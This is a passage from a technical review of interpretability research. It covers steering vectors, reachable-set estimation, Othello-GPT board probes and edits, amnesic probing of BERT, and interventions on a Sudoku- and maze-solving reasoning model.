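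This is narrower than the word "capability" may suggest. A user who typed an ordinary prompt would still get the wrong picture, and in some runs would never get the right one. Park and colleagues borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is using it in a particular situation. When a bilingual speaker is using one language, we have independent evidence of competence in the other, because the speaker has used it before. The circle models, however, had never drawn a small blue circle without help at this stage. Some did later, but by then training had changed the network.

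Sometimes a model's earlier behaviour shows that a simple change to the model did not have to create an ability from nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes findings that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) can mask abilities the original model had, and that simple changes to the model bring them back.

### Vectors fitted to the missing picture

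An independent study supports part of Park and colleagues' account but uses much stronger interventions. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained models on pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The full dataset had 1,000 images of each of 54 combinations of colours and shapes. On this balanced data, prompting and steering, which adds a vector to the prompt's hidden representation, each produced the requested combination more than 90 per cent of the time.

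They then made one property rarer, such as a red shape at the back. Accuracy declined gradually until about 1 per cent of images (roughly 540 of 54,000) had the property, and then fell steeply. When no training image had a square in front, prompts failed to produce one, but steering succeeded more than half the time. In another dataset, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts could not separate the two properties, but steering could with moderate success.

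These results confirm that internal changes can produce combinations that prompts do not. They don't show whether internal changes start to work earlier in training, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues varied the data instead of following the models through training. Their methods were also less reliable than Park and colleagues' results might suggest. For some unseen combinations, every method had near-zero accuracy.

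The steering vectors were trained on images of the target combination. An optimiser adjusted each vector to reduce the network's denoising error on those images, while the network's weights stayed fixed. Information about the missing picture could therefore enter through the vector. If a vector trained on pictures with a green square in front leads a model to draw a green square in front, those pictures may be part of the reason.

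However, when the training captions described fewer than two of the four properties, average accuracy fell below 30 per cent even with steering, although the training images were the same. If the vector could produce any image by itself, steering would have worked here too. The network's training therefore limited what the vector could do, but the experiment does not measure how much the training and the vector each contributed.

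*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) argues that trained diffusion models encode unseen combinations. Its method extracts simple components from the model's learned distribution, combines them in a separate teacher model and uses the teacher to guide sampling. The successful images are evidence that the trained model contains the components. They are weaker evidence that the model could combine the components itself, because the teacher does that step.

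Research on language models suggests that simple steering is limited in what it can supply. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering shifted traits such as sycophancy more readily than it produced the knowledge needed to imitate a public figure. Adding a "Marie Curie vector" could change a text's style, but it did not activate the facts of her life unless they were already in the context. This supports the view that a simple vector mostly adjusts what is already active. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks something, since the facts of Curie's life may be stored in its weights even when steering does not produce them.

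### A control that would separate the two

Comparing the network with a second one, trained on images that lack the relevant feature, would show how much of the result comes from the intervention. In the circle example, an experimenter could train the same kind of network for the same number of steps on large and small red circles, with no blue images. The experimenter would then apply the same family of edits to both networks, with the same number of attempts. If small blue circles appeared in both, the edits alone could produce the blue. If they appeared only in the original network, that network must have contributed something it learned from large blue circles.

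The same comparison would work for fitted vectors if the optimiser received the same target images for both networks. The difference in accuracy between the networks would measure what training on the ingredient had added. A stricter version would derive the vector without any image of the target. For instance, the experimenter could subtract the average hidden state for large red circles from the average for large blue circles, add the result to the hidden state for a prompt requesting a small red circle, and check whether the network drew a small blue one.

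The direction and size of the edit also need controls. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector with random vectors and vectors for other tasks, all rescaled to the same length. It also checks whether steering still works when the edit is no larger than the corresponding change in the model's own activations. If a random vector produced small blue circles as often as the chosen one, the effect could not be attributed to the chosen direction. The experimenter should also choose α and β on one set of training runs and test them on others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise fixes the intervention before evaluating it on held-out tests.

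Even a successful control would show only that the network had learned something the edit could use. It would not show whether the edited states drive the network's outputs when no edit is made.

### Estimating a reachable set

Park and colleagues tried a few settings and recorded whether any of them worked. Cheng and colleagues' method estimates the whole reachable set for a stated class of inputs. It starts from an initial state, such as the opening line of a conversation. A program then draws a control input at random from a chosen distribution, such as a request for a story that is 30 per cent formal. The model generates a reply, and a readout map turns the reply into a measurement. For formality, this map is another neural network that scores text from 0 to 1.

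Two replies almost never have exactly the same formality, so the method sorts measurements into bins. If the bins are 0.1 wide, the range from 0 to 1 has N = 10 of them. A bin counts if it contains at least a fraction p of the outputs.

The number of samples needed follows from the chance of missing a bin. One sample misses a particular bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives

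m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The N inside the maximum is there because fewer than N samples cannot fill N bins. For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the second term is

log(0.005) / log(0.95) = (−5.298) / (−0.0513) ≈ 103.3

so the method needs 104 samples. The formula makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of its output distribution.

Cheng and colleagues checked the guarantee on the language model Gemma3-4B. They used 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the true distribution and ran the estimate 200 times. With the 104 samples the bound required, the estimate found every relevant bin in more than 95 per cent of runs, as guaranteed. About 40 samples would have been enough in this case.

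An empty bin after 104 samples is evidence that fewer than 5 per cent of outputs fall there under the chosen inputs, but it does not prove that the output is unreachable. A bin that receives one output in a thousand would stay empty in about 90 per cent of such experiments. To detect it, p would have to be lowered to 0.001, which would require 5,296 samples.

### From one starting point to many

A user would also like to know whether an output is reachable from any opening line. Cheng and colleagues call a set of outputs controllable if it is reachable from every initial state, and they relax this to a share of at least 1 − α of initial states. They estimate the set by sampling k initial states and keeping only the bins that were reached from all of them, where

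k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ_C is the tolerated chance of exceeding it, and the experiments use α = 0.1. With ε and δ_C both at 0.05, k is 57. Errors in the individual reachable sets accumulate, so each set needs a much smaller δ than the 0.05 in the worked example, and therefore more samples. The toolkit uses the values that minimize the total number of samples.

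Keeping only bins reached from all the sampled states is a strict test. Suppose 95 per cent of initial states can reach a certain bin and the rest never do. The bin should count as controllable, but there is only about a 5 per cent chance that all 57 sampled states can reach it. Low coverage in the results therefore doesn't show that most opening lines fail.

### Formality, word length and object counts

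Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models in conversations of up to five turns. After each unsuccessful reply, the user's message stated the requested and measured values. None of the models could reach the full range of formality when the first request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B missed the requested value by a median of 0.09.

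Feedback did not always bring a model closer to its target. When Qwen3-4B was asked for a formality of 25.65 per cent, its first reply scored 12.27 and it then reached 25.24. When it was asked for 96.31 per cent, its first reply scored 99.72, and the following replies, which all began "Kindly proceed to the designated location", stayed above 99.6.

Success on one task did not predict success on another. When asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61 per cent of that range, SmolLM3-3B 18 per cent and Qwen3-4B 7 per cent. But Qwen3-4B had perfect control over whether a number was odd or even, and Gemma3-4B did not. Larger Qwen models generally did better, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 if both the request and the result were picked at random.

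For image models, the prompts asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, across 80 kinds of object. The readout map was an object detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, compared with about 7 for random counts. Its counts tended to rise with the number requested, with a median correlation above 0.9. The models had more difficulty placing an object at a requested position, and tended to put it in the centre.

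In the colour saturation experiment, FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, so their coverage was complete. But the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1, so the prompts had little control over it. A model that produced random saturations regardless of the request would also have complete coverage. Cheng and colleagues report correlations and errors as well because a reachable set alone can't show that the input determines the output.

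### Limits of the estimate

The experiments mainly use prompts, so they provide little evidence about what changing the hidden states could produce. The method would be straightforward to apply to the circles. Park and colleagues' classifier would be the readout map, and with four classes the bound would require 86 images for each saved copy of the model and each class of edits. An experimenter could compare the reachable sets for ordinary prompts, exaggerated prompts and changes to the conditioning vector, in both the original network and one trained without blue.

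Each estimate would hold only for the input distribution the experimenter sampled from. If the values of α and β that produce small blue circles were rare in that distribution, the circles could fall below the threshold p and drop out of the set, even though choosing those values deliberately would produce the circles every time. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not carry over to a different input distribution, readout map or set of initial states.

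The method also treats the model as a closed box, so it does not show why an output is missing. When a prompt fails to produce a small blue circle, the embedding may represent the request badly, or the denoising network may be unable to draw the combination. Either fault would leave the same bin empty. Telling them apart requires intervening on each part separately, as in Park and colleagues' transfer of the embedding networks.

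## Othello-GPT: a board state that can be read and changed

Editing the internal states of image models produced pictures that prompts did not, but those experiments did not show whether the models normally use those states. A network trained on the board game Othello allows a stricter test. Researchers can read the board from its hidden states, edit those states to change one tile, and see whether the predicted moves change as the rules require.

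### Learning legal moves from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 8 by 8 tiles that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, a player may place a disc on G1 if F1 holds an opponent's disc and E1 holds one of the player's own. The disc on a tile can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds the tile.

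In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, hidden states of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each tile outside the centre. It started from random weights and was trained only to predict the next move. It never received the rules, the board or the layout of the tiles.

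Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic version's top-ranked move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

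These figures cover only the top-ranked move. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the synthetic version assigns to illegal moves. This probability rose over the course of a game and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the hidden state at the latest move. The nonlinear probe computes softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂x)), where x is the hidden state and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

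| Network | Linear probe (%) | Nonlinear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Probes do better than this even on the untrained network, because its hidden states retain some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only about one percentage point on the untrained network, but by almost 19 points on the network trained on synthetic games, so its success depends on something the network learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

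### Changing one tile

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Run the network on a partial game and read the board B with the probe.
2. Choose a board B′ that differs from B in one tile, for instance with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one.
3. At a chosen layer, adjust the hidden state x at the latest move until the probe reports B′. Each adjustment replaces x with x − α · ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's prediction loss for B′ and α is the step size.
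4. Compute the next layer, adjust its hidden state in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the network's predicted moves with the moves that are legal on B′.

The repeated edits matter because later layers also use hidden states at earlier positions, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the researchers changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and a probe one layer later read the original colour again. After further edits, the new colour persisted.

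If B′ has N legal moves, the score compares them with the network's N most probable moves. It counts each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests with boards that can occur in legal play and 1,000 with boards that cannot. Editing the last five layers gave the best results.

| Type of board B′ | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
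|---|---|---|
| Can occur in legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Cannot occur in legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two lists have the same length, so each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the edited network made none in at least 94 per cent of cases.

The edit might also have changed other tiles by accident, but this would affect the score only if it changed which moves were legal. Adding a penalty for changes to other tiles did not clearly reduce the errors.

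Li and colleagues also edited each tile in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the synthetic version, the tiles with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other tiles mattered too, as expected of a network trained on strategic play. When a move trapped two lines of discs, breaking one did not remove the prediction, because under the rules of Othello the other still made the move legal.

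### Boards that no game can reach

No legal game produces a hidden state for an impossible board, so successful edits on these boards show which predictions the model can be made to produce, but they do not show what drives its predictions in ordinary games.

They do provide evidence about how the later layers work. A memorised table of familiar positions would have no entry for an impossible board. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the result is hard to reconcile with a network that has merely memorised correlations between moves. But the network could still use local rules about tiles, because a rule that checks E1, F1 and G1 works the same way whether or not the rest of the board could occur.

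The tests on possible boards are more relevant to normal operation. Even in these tests, the adjustment stops once the probe's output is B′, so the edited state may differ from any that a real game produces. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, therefore compared edited runs with real ones. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on each. They then edited the hidden state from one run to match the board in the other. In the middle layers, and especially early in the game, the resulting logits closely resembled those from the other run. This is good evidence that the board state drives the predictions, because both boards occur in ordinary play.

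### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the synthetic version improved from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent accuracy at the best layer. The nonlinear probe for black and white reached 98.7 per cent.

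The original linear probes failed because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then m · p, where 1 means black and −1 means white. As in the earlier example of h1 and h2, a linear probe cannot read this product even if the hidden state contains both m and p.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty tile but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, since 0.53 + 0.47/2 ≈ 0.76. The linear probes for black and white scored between 75 and 80 per cent at their best layers in the two studies, so they had learned little beyond which tiles were occupied.

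The new labels also simplified the intervention. Nanda and colleagues steered the hidden state by adding a single vector at each layer, the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen tile, rather than adjusting the state repeatedly by gradient descent. They also erased discs by pushing tiles towards "empty".

| Change to the tile | Average errors with no edit | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
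|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gradient edits worked even though their black and white labels did not match the network's own encoding of discs as "mine" or "yours". The player to move is fixed in any given position, so changing a disc from white to black also switches it between "mine" and "yours". Both methods therefore make the same change, and their similar success cannot show which labels the network uses. The linear probes provide better evidence, as do attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions.

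Li and colleagues described the representation as "nonlinear in an essential way" because a linear probe had failed to read it. The probe failed because its labels were black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A researcher who had tried only linear probes with these labels might have concluded that the network hardly tracked the discs' colours at all.

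Linear directions also make it easier to trace how the network computes the board. Each input word names the tile just played, and attention heads in the first layer pass that information to later positions. As a result, a probe that tells empty tiles from occupied ones is 76.8 per cent accurate before those heads and 98.9 per cent accurate after them. Nanda and colleagues found another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction affects the predictions, though less completely than the directions for the tiles themselves.

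### Where readout and control come apart

Even in Othello-GPT, a probe can read the board from layers where editing it does not change the predicted moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer version and found this in the last two layers, where linear probes reached 99.5 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues had likewise found that editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's reading but left too little computation to change the predictions.

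A one-layer version gave a similar result. Probes could decode the board from it, and it predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, but edits to the board did not change its predictions as expected. Its only layer is also its last, so little happens after an edit except the conversion to logits. That conversion only adds up contributions from the numbers in the hidden state, whereas the legality of a move depends on combinations of tiles. The result shows that the decoded board does not drive the output after the point of the edit, though the network might still use some information about the board within the layer. A version with four layers and one attention head per layer did respond to edits.

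The effect of an edit also depends on how many layers are edited. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers for the full effect, possibly because later layers also use information written by earlier ones or because later computation undoes the edit. Editing a single layer still had some effect in Li and colleagues' experiment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that one layer can be enough to read the board, while controlling it may require edits at several.

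From about move 30 of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This remained true when they required only 90 per cent of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles needed to make each move legal. Simpler clues may be enough to predict legal moves late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves.

Editing the board in late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network probably has several ways to reach a prediction, and the board state can determine the result even when another way could have supplied the answer. Hazineh and colleagues found weaker effects late in the game, but they edited one layer at a time and compared logits, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and counted wrong moves.

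### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it must process many moves in parallel to track the board, whereas an ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model does this with many local rules. For example, if A4 was the latest move and discs occupy B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. The rule sometimes assigns B4 or C4 to the wrong player, and later layers correct the mistake.

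Lin and colleagues found a similar arrangement for predicting moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, such as an opponent's disc on F1 with one's own on E1. For 75.2 per cent of these patterns, a single neuron in the fifth to seventh layers detected the pattern almost perfectly. Ablating pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 per cent and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15 per cent, so those neurons suppress legal moves. They may help spread probability evenly, which is the best prediction when the training games consist of random legal moves.

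An average drop of 1.5 per cent is small, and other neurons may have compensated for the ablation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a more targeted test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the neuron's activity. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the activity of such neurons with their trees' predictions left the network's accuracy high, while replacing it with their average activity reduced accuracy sharply.

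For each tile, Singh and colleagues then chose two patterns that each make a move there legal and set the neurons for one pattern to zero. Outside the central 16 tiles, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of the positions with that pattern. The same drop occurred in only 7.9 per cent of the positions where the other pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore serve particular patterns, but other components must also contribute, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions with the pattern whose neurons were set to zero.

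A network can use local rules and still represent the board. The trees take the states of individual tiles as input, and they worked about equally well when probes read those states from the network's own activations. The evidence fits a network that tracks the tiles and has many detectors, each using a few tiles. It counts against a single compact procedure for the whole board, although Lin and colleagues could not rule one out. A commenter on their post pointed out that a conventional program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks.

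Some parts of the computation do not fit short rules. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

### The same board after different games

Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues in which the board alone did not determine the championship version's predictions. The model predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board with the same player to move. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The synthetic version did not treat identical boards differently in this way.

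Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves and have a decodable board while relying on memorised patterns in the training games. The board was less readable in the championship version than in the synthetic one, with at least 9.4 per cent of tiles misclassified, so this isn't an example of a network failing to use a perfectly readable board. Still, the strong results for the synthetic version can't be assumed to hold for a network with the same architecture but different training games.

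Cao and colleagues tested readout on the synthetic version and left causal tests to future work. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones. Among illegal moves, they also distinguished between moves onto occupied tiles, moves that trapped no opposing discs and moves out of turn. A second method, which used no labels, measured how far the hidden state shifted between consecutive moves. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50.

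Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the comparison to seven language models trained on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it with highly similar features, so the readable board is less likely to be peculiar to one architecture. But they did not intervene on the features, and networks with identical hidden states can use those states differently, as networks A and B did.

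In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) show that similarity is a poor substitute for intervention. They trained models on several variants of Othello and used a probe from the ordinary game to edit boards in a variant. The edits worked about as well as those made with the variant's own probe, although the directions of the two probes were only moderately similar. Repeating the one-tile edit in each of Yuan and Søgaard's models would test whether those models also use the boards that probes can read.

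## Erasing what a probe reads: grammar in BERT and constraints in Sudoku

The edits to Othello-GPT changed a tile from one value to another. In amnesic probing, researchers instead delete a property and check whether the network gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

### Deleting a property by projection

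The method trains a linear probe and then removes the component of each hidden state that the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction ŵ of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The result lies in the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which the probe's weights give a score of 0. A probe for several classes has a weight matrix W, and the method projects onto the vectors h for which Wh = 0.

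Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers and averages (2, 1) for plural subjects and (−2, 1) for singular ones. Because real examples scatter around these averages, a probe might end up with the weights (3, 4), so that ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). For the plural average, h · ŵ = 2 and

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The probe's score is now 3 · 0.8 − 4 · 0.6 = 0. The singular average becomes (−1.76, 1.32), which also scores 0. But the two averages still differ, so a new probe could tell plural from singular.

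Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe on the projected states, projects again and repeats. It stops when a linear probe scores no more than one point above always guessing the most common class. In the example, a second round would leave (0, 0) in both cases. This would remove the property, but also the second number, which was unrelated to it. A probe with the weights (1, 0) would have needed only one round and left (0, 1) in both cases.

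Two controls check for such damage. One removes the same number of random directions and compares the effect. The other attaches the correct label for the deleted property to the hidden state and retrains the layer that predicts the word. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop. Elazar and colleagues call this second control a test of selectivity, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for probes.

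### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues deleted six properties from BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and without any deletion BERT predicted it correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) (%) | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
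| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, yet deleting that information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Deleting either set of part-of-speech tags did far more damage than removing random directions. The same comparison is not very informative for grammatical role, because deleting it meant removing 738 directions. A hidden state in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers, so removing any 738 directions leaves hardly anything. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8 per cent for grammatical role, but to more than 92 per cent for each of the other properties.

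Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for prediction (the rank correlation was close to zero, p = 0.871). However, raw accuracy is a poor measure here because the baselines differ so much. The probe for names has the highest accuracy of the six, but it gains only 7 points over the most common class. Subtracting the baselines raises the rank correlation in the table to about 0.77, though with six properties even that could be due to chance. The damage also increases in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, so Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a readable property need not matter, since it requires no ranking.

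In a second experiment, BERT had to fill in a hidden word, as it does in training. Deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered its accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6 per cent. Most of the loss was on small grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions dropped from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such errors if the network had lost information about which part of speech a sentence needs, but a general loss of information would not obviously produce them.

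Deleting information sometimes mattered in layers where probes could not read it accurately. When the word was masked, deleting part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers.

### The same test with fewer deletions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection needs no trained probe. For each class, it removes the direction from the average of all other hidden states to the average of that class. In the two-number example, this direction is (1, 0), and removing it deletes the property in a single round. LEACE also removes only a few directions, and it guarantees that no linear information about the property remains.

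| Property | Method | Directions removed | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

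In this repetition, removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two results would provide no evidence that BERT uses the properties. Deletion with either LEACE or mean projection did more damage than random removal for all three properties. Restoring the labels then brought accuracy to between 96 and 97 per cent.

The conclusion that BERT uses these properties therefore still holds, but the original experiment overestimated the effect. Deleting grammatical roles reduced performance by 87 points in that experiment but by only 7 with LEACE, so most of the original drop must have come from other information that INLP removed.

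### A puzzle solver with two hidden states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network in which deleting what a probe reads had almost no effect. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles on a grid without writing out any intermediate steps. For each cell it keeps two hidden states of 512 numbers, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, and updates them in turn:

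z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x̃)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x̃ is the encoded puzzle, and f_L and f_H are small transformers. In each of 16 steps, the model updates z_L four times and z_H twice, then computes an answer for every cell from z_H.

On very difficult Sudoku puzzles, linear probes on the final z_H predicted whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box with 88.3, 87.8 and 87.5 per cent accuracy, respectively. At the first step, accuracy was about 74 per cent. Probes on z_L were almost as accurate.

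These figures lack a baseline for always guessing the more common answer, which matters because for some of the properties one answer is much more common than the other. Another probe predicted with 82.5 per cent accuracy whether the digit in a cell was correct, but HRM filled in 81.8 per cent of cells correctly in the intervention tests, so always answering "correct" would have done about as well. The probe for the digit in a cell is more convincing, because it chose among ten options and was right 98.9 per cent of the time. z_H therefore clearly contains the current state of the solution.

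Rodrigues and Kang then removed each probe's direction, using the same projection formula as above, and compared the result with removing random directions. On both Sudoku and mazes, the changes were small and similar to those from the random controls.

When Rodrigues and Kang set all of z_H to zero at every step, cell accuracy on Sudoku fell by 19.3 points to 62.5 per cent, roughly the level of a standard transformer that processes the puzzle only once. Zeroing all of z_L at every step lowered accuracy by the same amount. When they zeroed z_H at a single step, the drop in accuracy grew from 6.8 points at the first step to 26.0 at the last, but for z_L it never exceeded one point.

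Patching provides better evidence than zeroing, because these states may never be zero. Rodrigues and Kang replaced z_H with the state from a different puzzle. Cell accuracy fell by 60.6 points when they patched at step 4 and by 66.7 points at step 15, and the answers shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints. Patching z_L at the same steps lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 0.1 points. So in Sudoku, z_H carries the developing solution from one step to the next.

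### Mazes: erasing and replacing disagree

In the maze task, HRM must mark a route from start to goal on a 30-by-30 grid. It draws a valid path about 93 per cent of the time and finds most of the route after the first update.

| Intervention on mazes | Change in valid paths: z_H (points) | Change in valid paths: z_L (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero at one step, largest loss | −38.5 | −4.5 |
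| Replace with the state from another maze, from step 4 until just before the last step | Little effect | −43 to −56 |
| Replace with the state from another maze, last step | −26 | Within the same range |

Zeroing z_L at any single step has little effect, but replacing it with the z_L of another maze ruins about half of the paths. This is probably because HRM can rebuild an erased z_L from z_H and the input, whereas a wrong route in z_L carries through to the answer. Some of the damage may also come from pairing a z_L from one maze with a z_H from another, which never happens in normal operation.

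The probes did not reveal this difference. They predicted whether the path was valid with 95.7 per cent accuracy from z_H and 92.1 per cent from z_L. The second figure is no better than always answering "valid".

### Fifty top features against fifty random ones

A property might be spread over many directions that no single probe captures, so Rodrigues and Kang used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for better directions. An SAE learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked 2,048 features by how strongly they activated, set the top 50 to zero, converted the result back into a hidden state and let HRM continue. For comparison, they did the same with 50 random features.

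On Sudoku, removing the top features reduced performance by 3.63 points and removing random ones reduced it by 3.40, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). On mazes, the drops were 2.99 points for the top features and 3.35 for random ones. Removing the top features was clearly more damaging only with sets of 16 features, at 3.08 points against 2.13. When Rodrigues and Kang trained HRM with a fuller calculation of its gradients, the drops were far larger but again almost identical, at 29.64 and 29.63 points. They conclude that HRM distributes its computation across the hidden state instead of concentrating it in a few features.

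Another possible explanation for the matching losses is that both interventions pass the hidden state through the SAE, which does not reproduce it perfectly. Rodrigues and Kang measured the losses against the untouched model, so the losses include this reconstruction error, which may account for most of the loss in both cases. Removing the random features may have added little. In one count of the dictionary, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1 per cent of the time or not at all. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of every 50 would have been almost always inactive, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Reconstruction error could also help explain why removing 32 features caused a loss of about 12 points, far more than removing 50. Passing the states through the SAE without removing any feature would show how much of the loss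 comes from this error.

The ranking also has a weakness, because a strongly active feature may not affect the answer. The same problem arises when researchers ablate the features behind a truth probe. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that future work rank features by their estimated effect on the output.

### From "no effect" to "not used"

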